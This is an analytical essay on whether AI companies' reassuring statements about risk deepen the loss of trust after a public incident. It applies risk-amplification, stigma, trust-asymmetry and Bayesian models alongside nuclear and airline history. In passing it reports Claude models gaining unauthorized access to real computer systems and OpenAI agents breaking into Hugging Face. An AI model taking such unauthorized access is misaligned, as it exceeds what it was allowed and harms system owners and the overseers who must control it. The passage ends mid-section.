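# Whether AI developers' reassuring messages about risk will backfire after a visible incident

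## The question and what AI developers say about risk

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, also tell the public and governments how dangerous those systems are and how well the companies control them. Some of these statements are reassuring and others are alarming. If a system later fails badly in public, people will look back at what its maker said. The question is whether they will trust the company less if it reassured them beforehand than if it spoke candidly.

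Interest in the question comes from a prediction that one serious AI failure could damage AI as the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) are usually said to have damaged nuclear power. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* argued in early 2025 that a single disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology would undermine public trust and lead to restrictive rules that stall the whole technology. It compared this to the way the accidents turned opinion against reactors and slowed their construction. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* draws the same parallel.

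Heads of AI companies also fear a Chernobyl-style event, according to a March 2026 report in The Economist that Tangermann relays in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. Tangermann also quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who prefers to compare AI with the airship, a technology abandoned after the Hindenburg disaster. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that by October top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were privately preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable.

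Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called a godfather of AI, said in November 2026, "Either later this year or next year we’ll see Chernobyl." According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, he meant an AI-powered attack on energy systems that takes down power grids or the financial system for an extended period. Just Security expects much the same kind of event but fears that an angry public would cripple a useful technology, while Hinton hopes that world leaders would finally take notice.

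In all of these forecasts, an incident leads to a loss of trust, whatever the companies said beforehand. The further claim that reassurance makes the loss worse needs its own evidence.

### Messages, trust and two tests of backfire

A reassuring message presents a risk as small or under control and leaves out or plays down doubts. A candid message gives the speaker's real estimate of the risk, including what could go wrong and what the speaker does not know. A candid message can be optimistic, as when an engineer who thinks a risk is tiny says so and states the remaining doubts. An alarming message is not candid if the speaker privately thinks the risk is tiny, as when an executive talks of extinction only to impress investors.

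A visible incident is a failure that the media report widely and that the public links to a named developer or to AI in general. It can damage two kinds of trust. Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a developer's honesty, competence and good intentions. Regulatory trust is a regulator's willingness to accept the developer's own account in place of inspection, proof or restriction. A bill before the Illinois legislature in 2026 would write regulatory trust into law by accepting developers' safety reports in place of the threat of damages. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the bill would shield developers from liability when their models cause serious harm, so long as they did not cause it "recklessly or intentionally" and agreed to publish safety reports.

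Strictly, a reassuring message backfires if it leaves trust lower after an incident than a candid message would have. Trust may also fall more steeply after a reassuring message than after a candid one, which is a different finding but can be mistaken for backfire. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, compare one candid developer with three versions of a reassuring one.

| Message before the incident | Trust before | Trust after | Fall | Steeper fall than candid? | Lower end point than candid? |
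|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 55 | 45 | 10 | – | – |
| Reassuring, case A | 70 | 50 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Reassuring, case B | 70 | 35 | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Reassuring, case C | 45 | 40 | 5 | No | Yes |

In case A, the reassuring developer starts with a 15-point lead in trust over the candid one. After the incident, it loses twice as much trust as the candid developer but still finishes five points ahead. Its messages therefore did not backfire overall, although a headline writer would say they did. In case B, the reassuring developer loses its whole lead and finishes behind the candid one.

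Let R₀ and R₁ be trust in the reassuring developer before and after the incident, and let C₀ and C₁ be trust in the candid developer at the same two times. The reassuring developer's head start is R₀ − C₀, and its extra fall is (R₀ − R₁) − (C₀ − C₁). It ends up less trusted than the candid developer (R₁ < C₁) exactly when its extra fall is larger than its head start.

In Case C, people disbelieve the reassurance from the outset, so the developer starts with less trust than its candid rival. It loses little after the incident because it has little to lose, but it still ends up less trusted than the rival. A pollster who looked only at the size of the drop would conclude that reassurance had done no harm.

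Polls taken before and after a real accident usually measure only one row of the table. To find the end point that candour would have produced, a researcher needs a second company, a second country or an experiment. The date of the last measurement also matters, because a gap that is wide a week after an accident may close within five years.

### What the developers have said

The warnings date back to at least 2015, when Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

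The warnings continued in 2025 and 2026. In a passage that Just Security quotes, OpenAI said early in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. On a podcast that year, Altman compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined its scientists asking what they had done. In October 2025 he discussed with the economist Tyler Cowen why unintended persuasion by AI worries him more than a deliberate takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Amodei wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up" in a January 2026 essay of about 19,000 words, which covered risks ranging from bioweapons to the concentration of economic power.

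By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei kept warning as Anthropic sold its shares to the public. Kennedy (2026) remarked in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that if the AI bubble bursts, Anthropic's new investors cannot say its boss failed to warn them.

AI developers also make claims of control. In September 2026 the BBC played clips of Altman on why the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing, and of Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, summarized Huang's message as "everything is going to be fine", a hostile paraphrase by a long-standing critic of the industry. Marcus also recalls that Altman himself answered "You shouldn’t" three years earlier, when a Bloomberg reporter asked him why anyone should trust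 him with so much power.

Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), posted on 9 July, combines candor with reassurance. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that many people wonder whether the benefits of AI outweigh its costs, and promises to be clear about ways it might fall short of its goals. It also reassures readers by citing its investment in safeguards against misuse and crediting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, with "impartial oversight". Anthropic gives no estimate of how well the safeguards work. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

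Critics had already noticed the tension in Anthropic's position. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company's early writings committed it to "sound the alarm" if the evidence turned bad, but that its leaders have since said they are very optimistic that they can control AI. The post finds no clear rule for when Anthropic would stop.

### Different audiences

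The messages are mixed in large part because companies speak to several audiences at once. OpenAI in April 2026 is the clearest case. On 10 April, a man who had written a manifesto about AI causing human extinction threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman published a blog post the same day telling the public that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Around the same time, the company's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote to staff that "our positive message will win over time" and that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", restriction and the belief that AI belongs in the hands of a few.

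Legislators heard yet another message. Platformer reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois liability bill after lobbying against California's SB 1047 (a bill to set safety standards for the largest models, which the governor vetoed) and pressing the European Union to weaken its AI Act. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions into a political committee opposed to state regulation, around the time the company published a white paper proposing a public wealth fund and stronger safety nets. A company that asks lawmakers for lighter rules implies, even if it doesn't say so, that the danger is manageable without heavier ones. Lawmakers may remember that longer than they remember the company's blog posts.

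Corporate customers and the general public hear different messages about risk from Anthropic. Corporate customers hear about the safety of its product. Amodei told Fortune that safety "continues to be the highest-level focus", and Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, writes that this positioning has assured business buyers that Claude carries less risk than its competitors. The general public hears about bioweapons and lost jobs. A company can consistently believe that AI as a whole is dangerous and that its own version is the safest on sale, but someone whose systems Claude has just damaged will have taken only the second belief as a promise.

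AI developers sometimes acknowledge concerns and offer reassurance in the same conversation. In a 90-minute interview with the comedian Theo Von in July 2025, Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI and then offered what Fortune (2025) described as a hopeful vision.

### Who made the public afraid

In the week after the attack on Altman's house, OpenAI's staff began to blame alarming talk for public hostility. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that Lehane contrasted people who promise beachside leisure for everyone with "doomers" who have a dark view of humanity. Lehane pointed out that the extreme predictions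 had not come true, and he thought the industry's job was to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. Altman had asked everyone in a blog post to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

Platformer answered that Altman had spent a decade escalating it. It argued that people had believed the builders, so they were bound to find a request for calm from the same builders unconvincing. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The New Republic agreed with Lehane that the industry's messaging had fed the backlash, but it blamed promises as well as threats. Executives, it said, talked of extinction and mass unemployment while offering ordinary people no benefit large enough to justify higher electricity bills. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to the memo about Anthropic and urged OpenAI's leaders to stop caricaturing their rival.

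The argument resumed over a commercial called "There's hope in hard questions", which Anthropic ran as part of its July campaign. Gioino describes a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones, while voices ask questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" and who will hit the brakes if someone has to. About halfway through, the questions change direction. On the campaign's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, Anthropic says it travelled across the United States to collect people's questions, concerns and hopes.

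TechRadar reported mixed reactions to the film. Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire". Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* criticized the film for casting Anthropic as the good guy of AI, a message that "chafes against public perception of the technology".

Gioino goes further and thinks any company that talks about safety in public is making a mistake. She argues that airlines learned this early. According to the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s they kept mountains, night flying, open water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The security expert Glen Winn says the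 industry then permanently stopped using the word "safe". Gioino concludes that Anthropic's warnings impress engineers, investors and corporate buyers but leave everyone else thinking that all AI companies are ushering in a dystopia.

The Pan Am story does not quite support her, because Pan Am's campaign was a reassuring message and a disaster followed it. If anything, the case counts against reassurance. The airlines then chose silence, which is neither reassuring nor candid, and they could leave the subject to the safety briefings that the law requires on every flight. AI developers have no such briefing to rely on. The Anthropic film is not strictly a candid message either, because it presents fears voiced by other people and gives no estimate of how likely they are to come true.

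Amodei replied in August 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He agreed that the public views AI negatively and called this a big problem, but denied that warnings from him or other leaders were the main cause. He wrote that people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry for reasons that "go back decades", and that they expect each new technology to be used against them. He did not think a glitzy campaign with a positive spin would fix this. He thought talk of AI curing cancer now strikes most people as deceptive, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

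Neither side has strong evidence. Lehane and Gioino infer that warnings increased hostility because the two rose together, but electricity bills, job fears and worries about children were rising at the same time. Amodei has the same data and an obvious interest in avoiding blame. If he is right that people assume every corporate statement conceals something, they will discount candid messages too, and candour would do less to protect a company later.

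### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics go further than Lehane and say the warnings were always a sales pitch. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* calls them as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

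Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest version in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He starts with the cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, a method other industries copied. He says AI executives instead draw attention to a future catastrophe, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms look small and suggests that only the people who built such powerful systems can control them.

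He offers three pieces of evidence. American and European policy documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society, but by September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement. She praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. None of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, including Musk, observed it.

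The broken moratorium is the strongest of these, since we might expect people who believed what they had signed to act on it. They could answer that stopping alone would only have handed the lead to a competitor. The timing is weaker evidence. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a politician who had used it might well take larger risks more seriously in 2023 than in 2021 without a strategist's influence. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they made a secret agreement.

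The age of the warnings counts against the charge. Altman published his warnings seven years before OpenAI had ChatGPT to sell. Platformer also cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which in April 2026 was finding new security holes in decades-old software, as evidence that the chief executives had been honest about new risks. Hinton, who is no apologist for the industry, told Kennedy that he was pleased to see Anthropic warn about its own technology.

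A warning can be both sincere and good for business, and the mix varies with the subject. A claim that AI will take half of all entry-level office jobs implies that the product works, and Angelo notes that such statements may help justify the companies' valuations. A warning that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is less attractive to customers. Sincerity matters for backfire because a candid message has to give the speaker's real estimate. If Kayser-Bril is right, much of what looks like candour in the record is a third kind of message, exaggerated alarm, and nobody should expect it to earn the credit that honesty might. Even sincere warnings will earn no credit if the public has decided that they were advertising.

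### Why the nuclear comparison is awkward

Kayser-Bril remarks that the nuclear industry, despite its familiarity with catastrophic risk, always played down either the likelihood or the severity of an accident and never tried to sell itself by warning of disaster. If so, its history is one of reassurance followed by accidents. AI developers have given people both warnings and reassurance, and it is hard to say in advance which they will remember.

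After a serious incident, journalists will be able to quote both a developer's warnings and its reassurances. Together, these could make the company look reckless and dishonest, because it knew about the risk and told customers not to worry. That would be worse than the position of a reactor operator who had only been complacent. But the warnings could also help, as Kennedy's remark about Anthropic's investors suggests, by allowing the company to say that it had told everyone. OpenAI has already faced a mild version of this problem. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* includes both talk of the company's commitment to alignment and a debate over whether it had taken security seriously before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

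How closely a developer's warning matched the failure is likely to matter more than how prominent the warning was. Nearly all the famous warnings concern humanity, the economy or weapons that do not yet exist, while the reassurances tend to concern current products and the current year. Executives told Curi they expect a cyberattack that shuts down banks or water supplies. People who lose running water may not give a developer much credit for having signed a sentence about extinction in 2023. The relevant message would be whatever the developer had said about its safeguards against cyberattacks.

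AI developers also start with less public goodwill than the promoters of nuclear power did. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, so its promoters had support to lose. In a Quinnipiac poll that Gioino cites, more than three-quarters of respondents said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. That looks more like case C in the table than case A or B. With trust already this low, a small drop after an AI incident would not show that reassurance had been harmless.

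Because OpenAI's executives advertise a positive message while Anthropic's advertise hard questions, an incident at each company would allow a rough comparison of how well the two approaches hold up. The comparison would work only if people judged the companies separately, and they may not if Gioino is right that one company's talk of danger affects the public's view of them all.

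## Theories of how an incident damages trust

Whether people blame one AI company or all of them depends partly on how they hear about an incident and what they take it to mean. The best-known account is the social amplification of risk, in which media, groups and institutions enlarge or shrink the response to a hazard. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes produce enormous reactions. Their main example was Three Mile Island. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

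### How society amplifies a risk

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a report or the discovery of pollution. People then receive pieces of information about the risk, called signals. Most people have no direct experience of hazards such as nuclear reactors, so the signals reach them through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, such as scientists, public agencies, news media, campaigners and friends. Each station passes on some signals, drops others and adds an interpretation. For example, American newspapers treated the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident in Japan as an isolated natural disaster, while German newspapers discussed energy policy, according to research that Bearth and Siegrist (2022) review in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*.

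Public reaction to an incident depends partly on how much coverage it gets, how dramatic that coverage is, whether experts openly disagree, and whether it evokes symbols such as the mushroom cloud. During the Three Mile Island accident, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring claims can offset such messages, even when coverage is balanced. They cite Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

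People then judge what the event implies about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more, because it suggests that nobody is in control and worse may follow.

The public response has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, higher insurance costs and new rules. These can reach companies that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

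Loss of trust is another secondary effect that feeds back into the amplification of risk. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, describes distrust of institutions as an important factor in this amplification. A company that loses trust in its first incident should therefore expect a stronger reaction to its second.

A reassuring message can itself be an alarming signal. Kasperson and colleagues list several events with potentially high signal value, including a statement by regulators that a contaminant in the water poses only very low risks compared with other risks. They suggest that people take such a statement to mean that the managers do not care who gets hurt and do not understand the long-term effects. If so, reassurance can reduce trust before anything has gone wrong, as in case C of the earlier table. However, they offer this only as an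 illustration and report no measurements to support it.

### The test on hazard events

The same research program tested the framework on a database of news events. An early conference report, *Social amplification of risk* (1989), used 128 hazard events and concluded that amplification substantially shapes their social and economic impact. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) gives the fuller analysis, using 108 events, nearly all from North America between 1976 and 1987.

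Students at the University of Oregon read a very short summary of each event, such as "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination". They rated how badly those in charge seemed to be managing such risks, how much danger remained, and what they themselves would be willing to do about it. The researchers counted follow-up news stories, and a panel of 12 specialists in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics scored each event's political and economic impact.

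Burns and colleagues then fitted a structural model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each factor affects the others. An increase of one standard deviation in public response went with an increase of 0.50 standard deviations in impact, and the same increase in media coverage went with an increase of 0.32. The number of casualties had no detectable direct effect on public response. Perceived incompetence affected public response almost as strongly as the scale of the event did, and it affected the final impact more than casualties did.

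One pair of events suggests that candour may make a company seem less incompetent. A manufacturer that voluntarily recalled candy bars after finding salmonella scored 2.96 for perceived incompetence, among the lowest 5% of events. The discovery of a cancer-causing pesticide in flour and pancake mix scored 6.60, among the highest 5%. Both hazards were serious, but the candy manufacturer had announced the problem itself. It had also removed the candy from sale, so the students may have been rewarding the recall rather than the honesty.

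The study's evidence is limited because the respondents were students reporting what they would do and the impact scores were expert guesses. When the researchers repeated the exercise with new students and panelists, the overall structure held up but many of the coefficients changed. The results support the view that people react more to apparent mismanagement than to the number of deaths. The main gap for the question of backfire is that no variable records what the company had said beforehand, so the results can't show whether an earlier reassurance makes people judge the management more harshly.

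### Objections to the framework

The oldest objection, which Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised in 1988, is that nobody can call a response amplified without knowing how large it should have been. For example, according to the James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, a researcher can count mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter but can't determine how many are too many. In practice, the experts' estimate becomes the standard, so the public is wrong by definition whenever it disagrees with them. The essay adds that neglected risks can also end in disaster, as at Grenfell Tower, the London apartment block that burned in 2017.

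Bearth and Siegrist share the worry about who sets the right level of concern. They add that the framework is too metaphorical, and its parts too interdependent, to test empirically. Some of its creators largely concede this. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) call it "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and defend it as a way to organize research from several disciplines. They describe a study of the American opioid crisis that found the framework useful for arranging historical information but not for predicting.

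The framework's lack of a standard for how worried people should be is not much of a problem here, because we can detect backfire by comparing two developers after the same kind of incident. Its lack of predictions is more serious, because the framework could explain either a reassurance that calmed people or one that enraged them.

Bearth and Siegrist also argue that German politicians turned against nuclear power after Fukushima partly because they feared losing the public's trust with elections approaching. Governments can therefore tighten the rules because they expect trust to collapse, whether or not it does.

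### Stigma and how it differs from distrust

Stigma is a lasting negative mark on a technology, place or company that leads people to avoid it regardless of its measured risk. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) traces stigma to mental images. Through experience and news coverage, people come to associate these images with good or bad feelings, which then lead them to approach or avoid the thing.

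Slovic and other researchers developed a measure of this while studying whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain would drive visitors away from Nevada. They asked people what came to mind when they thought of a city, and to rate each image from –2 to +2. One respondent's images of San Diego included good beaches and a zoo, and their ratings totalled +10. The images of Los Angeles included smog, crowds and dirt, and totalled –9. In one study, such scores predicted where people went on vacation over the next 18 months.

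Distrust is a judgment that people are dishonest, incompetent or uncaring. Stigma attaches to a product or technology, and can persist even when nobody distrusts the people behind it. In 1990, Perrier's bottled water turned out to contain traces of benzene, which causes cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration judged that there was no health risk, and Perrier withdrew every bottle worldwide. It still lost half its share of the American market for imported mineral water the following year. A customer could have believed both the company and the regulator and still picked another brand.

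Kunreuther and Slovic also offer an economic measure of stigma. Let B be the price of a product without risk, p the probability of harm and L the cost of that harm. A buyer who averages the outcomes should pay S = B − pL. If the market price V is lower than S, the difference S − V is the stigma. Suppose an AI service would be worth $100 without risk and carries a 1% chance of a $500 loss. It should sell for $95. If customers will pay only $80, the stigma is $15 by this formula. But a customer who thinks the chance of loss is 4% would also pay $80, without any stigma. To distinguish stigma from a higher estimate of the risk, a researcher has to ask customers how likely they think a loss is.

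Better information can cure distrust if people accept it, but Kunreuther and Slovic think it does little for stigma, much as air safety statistics do little for someone with a phobia of flying. Stigma may also outlast the fear that started it. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes research on genetically modified (GM) food in which perceived risk rose and fell with media coverage, but perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year.

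If this theory is right, candor about risk may do little to protect a company. In the 1970s, opponents of a liquefied gas terminal in Oxnard, California, publicized a consultant's maps of worst-case explosions. Residents could find their own house under a cloud of vapor on at least one map, and the maps gave no probabilities. A federal agency had calculated that the odds against one of the worst scenarios, with 130,000 deaths, ran to more than 55 digits. The state legislature still passed a law that ruled out the site. An AI developer that describes a blackout or an engineered plague may give people a similar image, even if it also states the odds.

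Denials can also do harm. Kunreuther and Slovic cite an experiment on innuendo in which a sentence such as "Ginger is not using drugs" damaged a person's image as much as a direct accusation. On this account, silence looks safer than either candour or reassurance, which is roughly what the airlines concluded. Preventing the incident is safer still, and Kunreuther and Slovic recommend that companies spend more on prevention than the direct losses alone would justify.

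### Trust asymmetry

Trust asymmetry is the claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, used it to help explain why conflicts over risk are so hard to settle. The evidence came from a survey about the management of an imaginary nuclear power plant. People rated how much each of 45 possible news events, considered on its own, would raise or lower their trust (data record, Slovic, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, 1998). Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it.

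Kunreuther and Slovic give several reasons why an accident affects trust more than safe operation does. An accident is a definite event with a date, while the good events in a day of safe operation are hard to count. Even when people notice both, they give bad news more weight, and they find its sources more credible. Distrust then perpetuates itself. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich supported the point about credibility in 2001, finding that people had more confidence in reports of a health danger than in reports that there was none.

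One weakness of the survey is that its good and bad events may not have been equal in size. A fair test would need news as good as a cover-up is bad, and it is not obvious what that would be. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry also depends on how specific the information is and how dangerous the hazard is.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But most of the British public already disliked GM food, so the bad news may have weighed more because it agreed with what people thought. If so, supporters of a technology should discount bad news about it, and the asymmetry should shrink or even reverse among them. Attitudes to AI are already poor, so an AI incident should damage trust more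 than a success builds it, whether the asymmetry is general or depends on prior beliefs.

Asymmetry predicts that trust will fall steeply after an incident whether a company had been candid or reassuring, so it does not by itself imply that reassurance backfires. The backfire prediction also assumes that the incident exposes the earlier message as false. Kunreuther and Slovic count both lies and accidents as events that destroy trust, so a company that had given false reassurance would lose trust for both reasons.

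### What a reasonable listener would conclude

A simple probability calculation can show how much an incident should damage belief in a company's honesty. Suppose a developer says its system has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident this year. A listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer is honest and the risk is 1%, and a 20% chance that the developer is understating a true risk of 10%. If an incident happens, the listener's confidence that the developer is honest should fall from 80% to about 29%.

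Imagine 1,000 developers in this position. Of the 800 straight ones, 8 have an incident. Of the 200 spinning ones, 20 do. Only 8 of the 28 developers with an incident were straight, so the listener's confidence should drop from 80% to about 29%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence:

P(straight | incident) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 0.29

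A listener who starts out only 20% sure that the company is honest ends at about 2%. The same evidence cuts the odds of honesty tenfold in both cases, but here trust falls by 18 points instead of 51 because, as in case C, a distrusted company has little trust left to lose.

A year without an incident, by contrast, raises the first listener's confidence from 80% to only 81.5%. After an incident, it would take about 24 such years to bring it back to 80%. Both kinds of developer would usually go a year without an incident, so such a year is weak evidence of which kind this one is. At least some of Slovic's asymmetry could therefore be sound reasoning about rare events rather than a bias against good news.

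The example leaves out a developer who sincerely believed the 1% figure and was wrong. People cannot tell from the incident alone whether a developer was mistaken or lying. Leaked emails or a whistleblower might reveal a lie, which could then damage trust more than the incident itself.

#### What a candid forecast protects

If the developer had said 10%, the incident would give no reason to suspect spin, because in the example a spinning developer with a true risk of 10% would have said 1%. A suspicious listener might still think that a spinning developer would say 10% when the truth was 20%. The incident would then lower belief in the developer's honesty from 80% to 67%, rather than to 29%. The loss of trust depends on the ratio between the risk that people suspect and the risk that the developer stated.

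An incident can increase trust in a developer whose warnings critics consider a sales pitch. If a listener worries that the developer says the risk is 10% when it is really 1%, an incident raises the listener's confidence in the developer's honesty to about 98%.

An honest forecast does not protect a developer's reputation for competence after an incident. For example, a listener might be 70% confident that a developer's safeguards are good, where the risk of an incident is 5% with good safeguards and 20% with poor ones. An honest developer who is equally unsure would forecast the weighted average, 9.5%. Out of 1,000 such developers, 35 with good safeguards and 60 with poor ones would have an incident. After an incident, the listener's confidence that the safeguards are good therefore falls from 70% to 37% (35 out of 95).

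An incident may also weaken people's belief in the developer's good intentions. People who hear that a company expected trouble and released the system anyway could decide that it was truthful but reckless. A candid message can help if it also explains why the company thought the risk was worth taking and who agreed to it.

### When reassurance is a good bet

Reassurance can backfire after an incident and still be a good bet for the company that offers it, because the incident may never happen. Let g be the number of points of trust that a reassuring developer has over a candid one if there is no incident, and h the number by which it trails if there is one. With p as the probability of an incident, the expected advantage of reassurance is

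(1 − p)g − ph

This is positive when p is below g/(g + h).

In case B of the earlier table, the reassuring developer led by 15 points before the incident and trailed by 10 afterwards. The break-even probability of an incident is therefore 15/(15 + 10), or 60%. Although case B is a clear example of backfire, reassurance would still be the better choice on average if the probability of an incident was below 60%. If the developer led by only 5 points before an incident and trailed by 20 afterwards, the threshold would be 20%.

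The length of the period considered can determine whether reassurance is worthwhile. With a steady 10% chance of an incident each year, the chance of at least one is 19% over two years and 27% over three. If the threshold is 20%, reassurance would be worthwhile for an executive who plans to leave after two years but not for one who stays for three. In case A, the reassuring developer was still ahead after the incident, so reassurance is worthwhile at any probability. In case C, it was behind from the start, so reassurance is never worthwhile.

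The formula gives every point of trust equal weight, but a fall from 40 to 30 might push a government into requiring licenses, while a fall from 70 to 60 might change nothing. It also counts only trust in one company. If customers and regulators blame the whole industry, as cheese buyers did, a company that reassures the public keeps the gain but shares the loss with its rivals.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows p, the probability of an incident, and that the message does not change it. A developer who believes its own reassurances will underestimate p. Regulators who believe them may inspect less, which makes an incident more likely. The calculation does not account for the people an incident would hurt, or for whether it is right to mislead them.

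### The cushion theory

A rival theory is that a good reputation protects a company in a crisis. People who think well of a company look for explanations that don't blame it, such as a clever attacker, a careless customer or bad luck. In the Bayesian example, such a listener would think the incident almost as likely to happen to an honest developer as to one that spins, and so would barely change their opinion of the developer. The work on prior beliefs about GM food is consistent with this theory.

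In the strong form of the theory, a well-regarded company loses fewer points than a poorly regarded one. In the weak form, it may lose as many or more, but it starts far enough ahead to finish higher. The Bayesian arithmetic supports the weak form, since the company that starts at 80% falls 51 points to 29%, while its rival ends at 2%. A good reputation could also have the opposite effect, if people who expected more of a company feel betrayed and punish it more harshly. Field studies of company crises provide evidence on which of these happens.

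How much a good reputation protects an AI developer after an incident depends largely on where it came from. An incident does not erase years of reliable service. But if the reputation rests mainly on the company's own assurances, it offers less protection because the incident discredits those assurances.

| Theory | Expected result of an incident | Expected effect of earlier reassurance |
|---|---|---|
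| Social amplification | Trust falls most if the event suggests incompetence or worse to come | Harmful if people take it as concealment or indifference, otherwise unclear |
| Trust asymmetry | A fast fall and a slow recovery for any company | An extra loss if the reassurance looks like a lie |
| Stigma | People avoid the product even if they believe the company | Small, because images matter more than assurances |
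| Bayesian listener | Trust falls according to how strongly the incident suggests dishonesty | Harmful if people suspect that the true risk was far above the stated one |
| Cushion | A well-regarded company loses less, or ends higher | Protective if it had built real goodwill |

The hardest case for these theories is a company that people trusted because it had reassured them. A fair test would compare that company with a candid one that had an equally good record and suffered the same failure.

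## What official inquiries found about reassurance before disasters

Official investigators can read internal papers and question witnesses, so they can compare what an organization told the public with what its staff knew. Their conclusions about how the message affected public trust are less well supported, because few of them measure trust.

It matters what the speaker knew, because reassurances that sound much the same to the public can be wrong in different ways. A sincere speaker has looked at the evidence fairly and is mistaken. A negligent speaker also believes the message, but failed to check it or dropped a doubt that an adviser had raised. A dishonest speaker knows the message is false.

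### The Atomic Energy Commission's admission

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its publicity stressed that reactor designs prevented most accidents and contained the rest. Thomas Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, calls this policy "trust the experts" in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). The industry welcomed public hearings because it expected more information to reassure people further.

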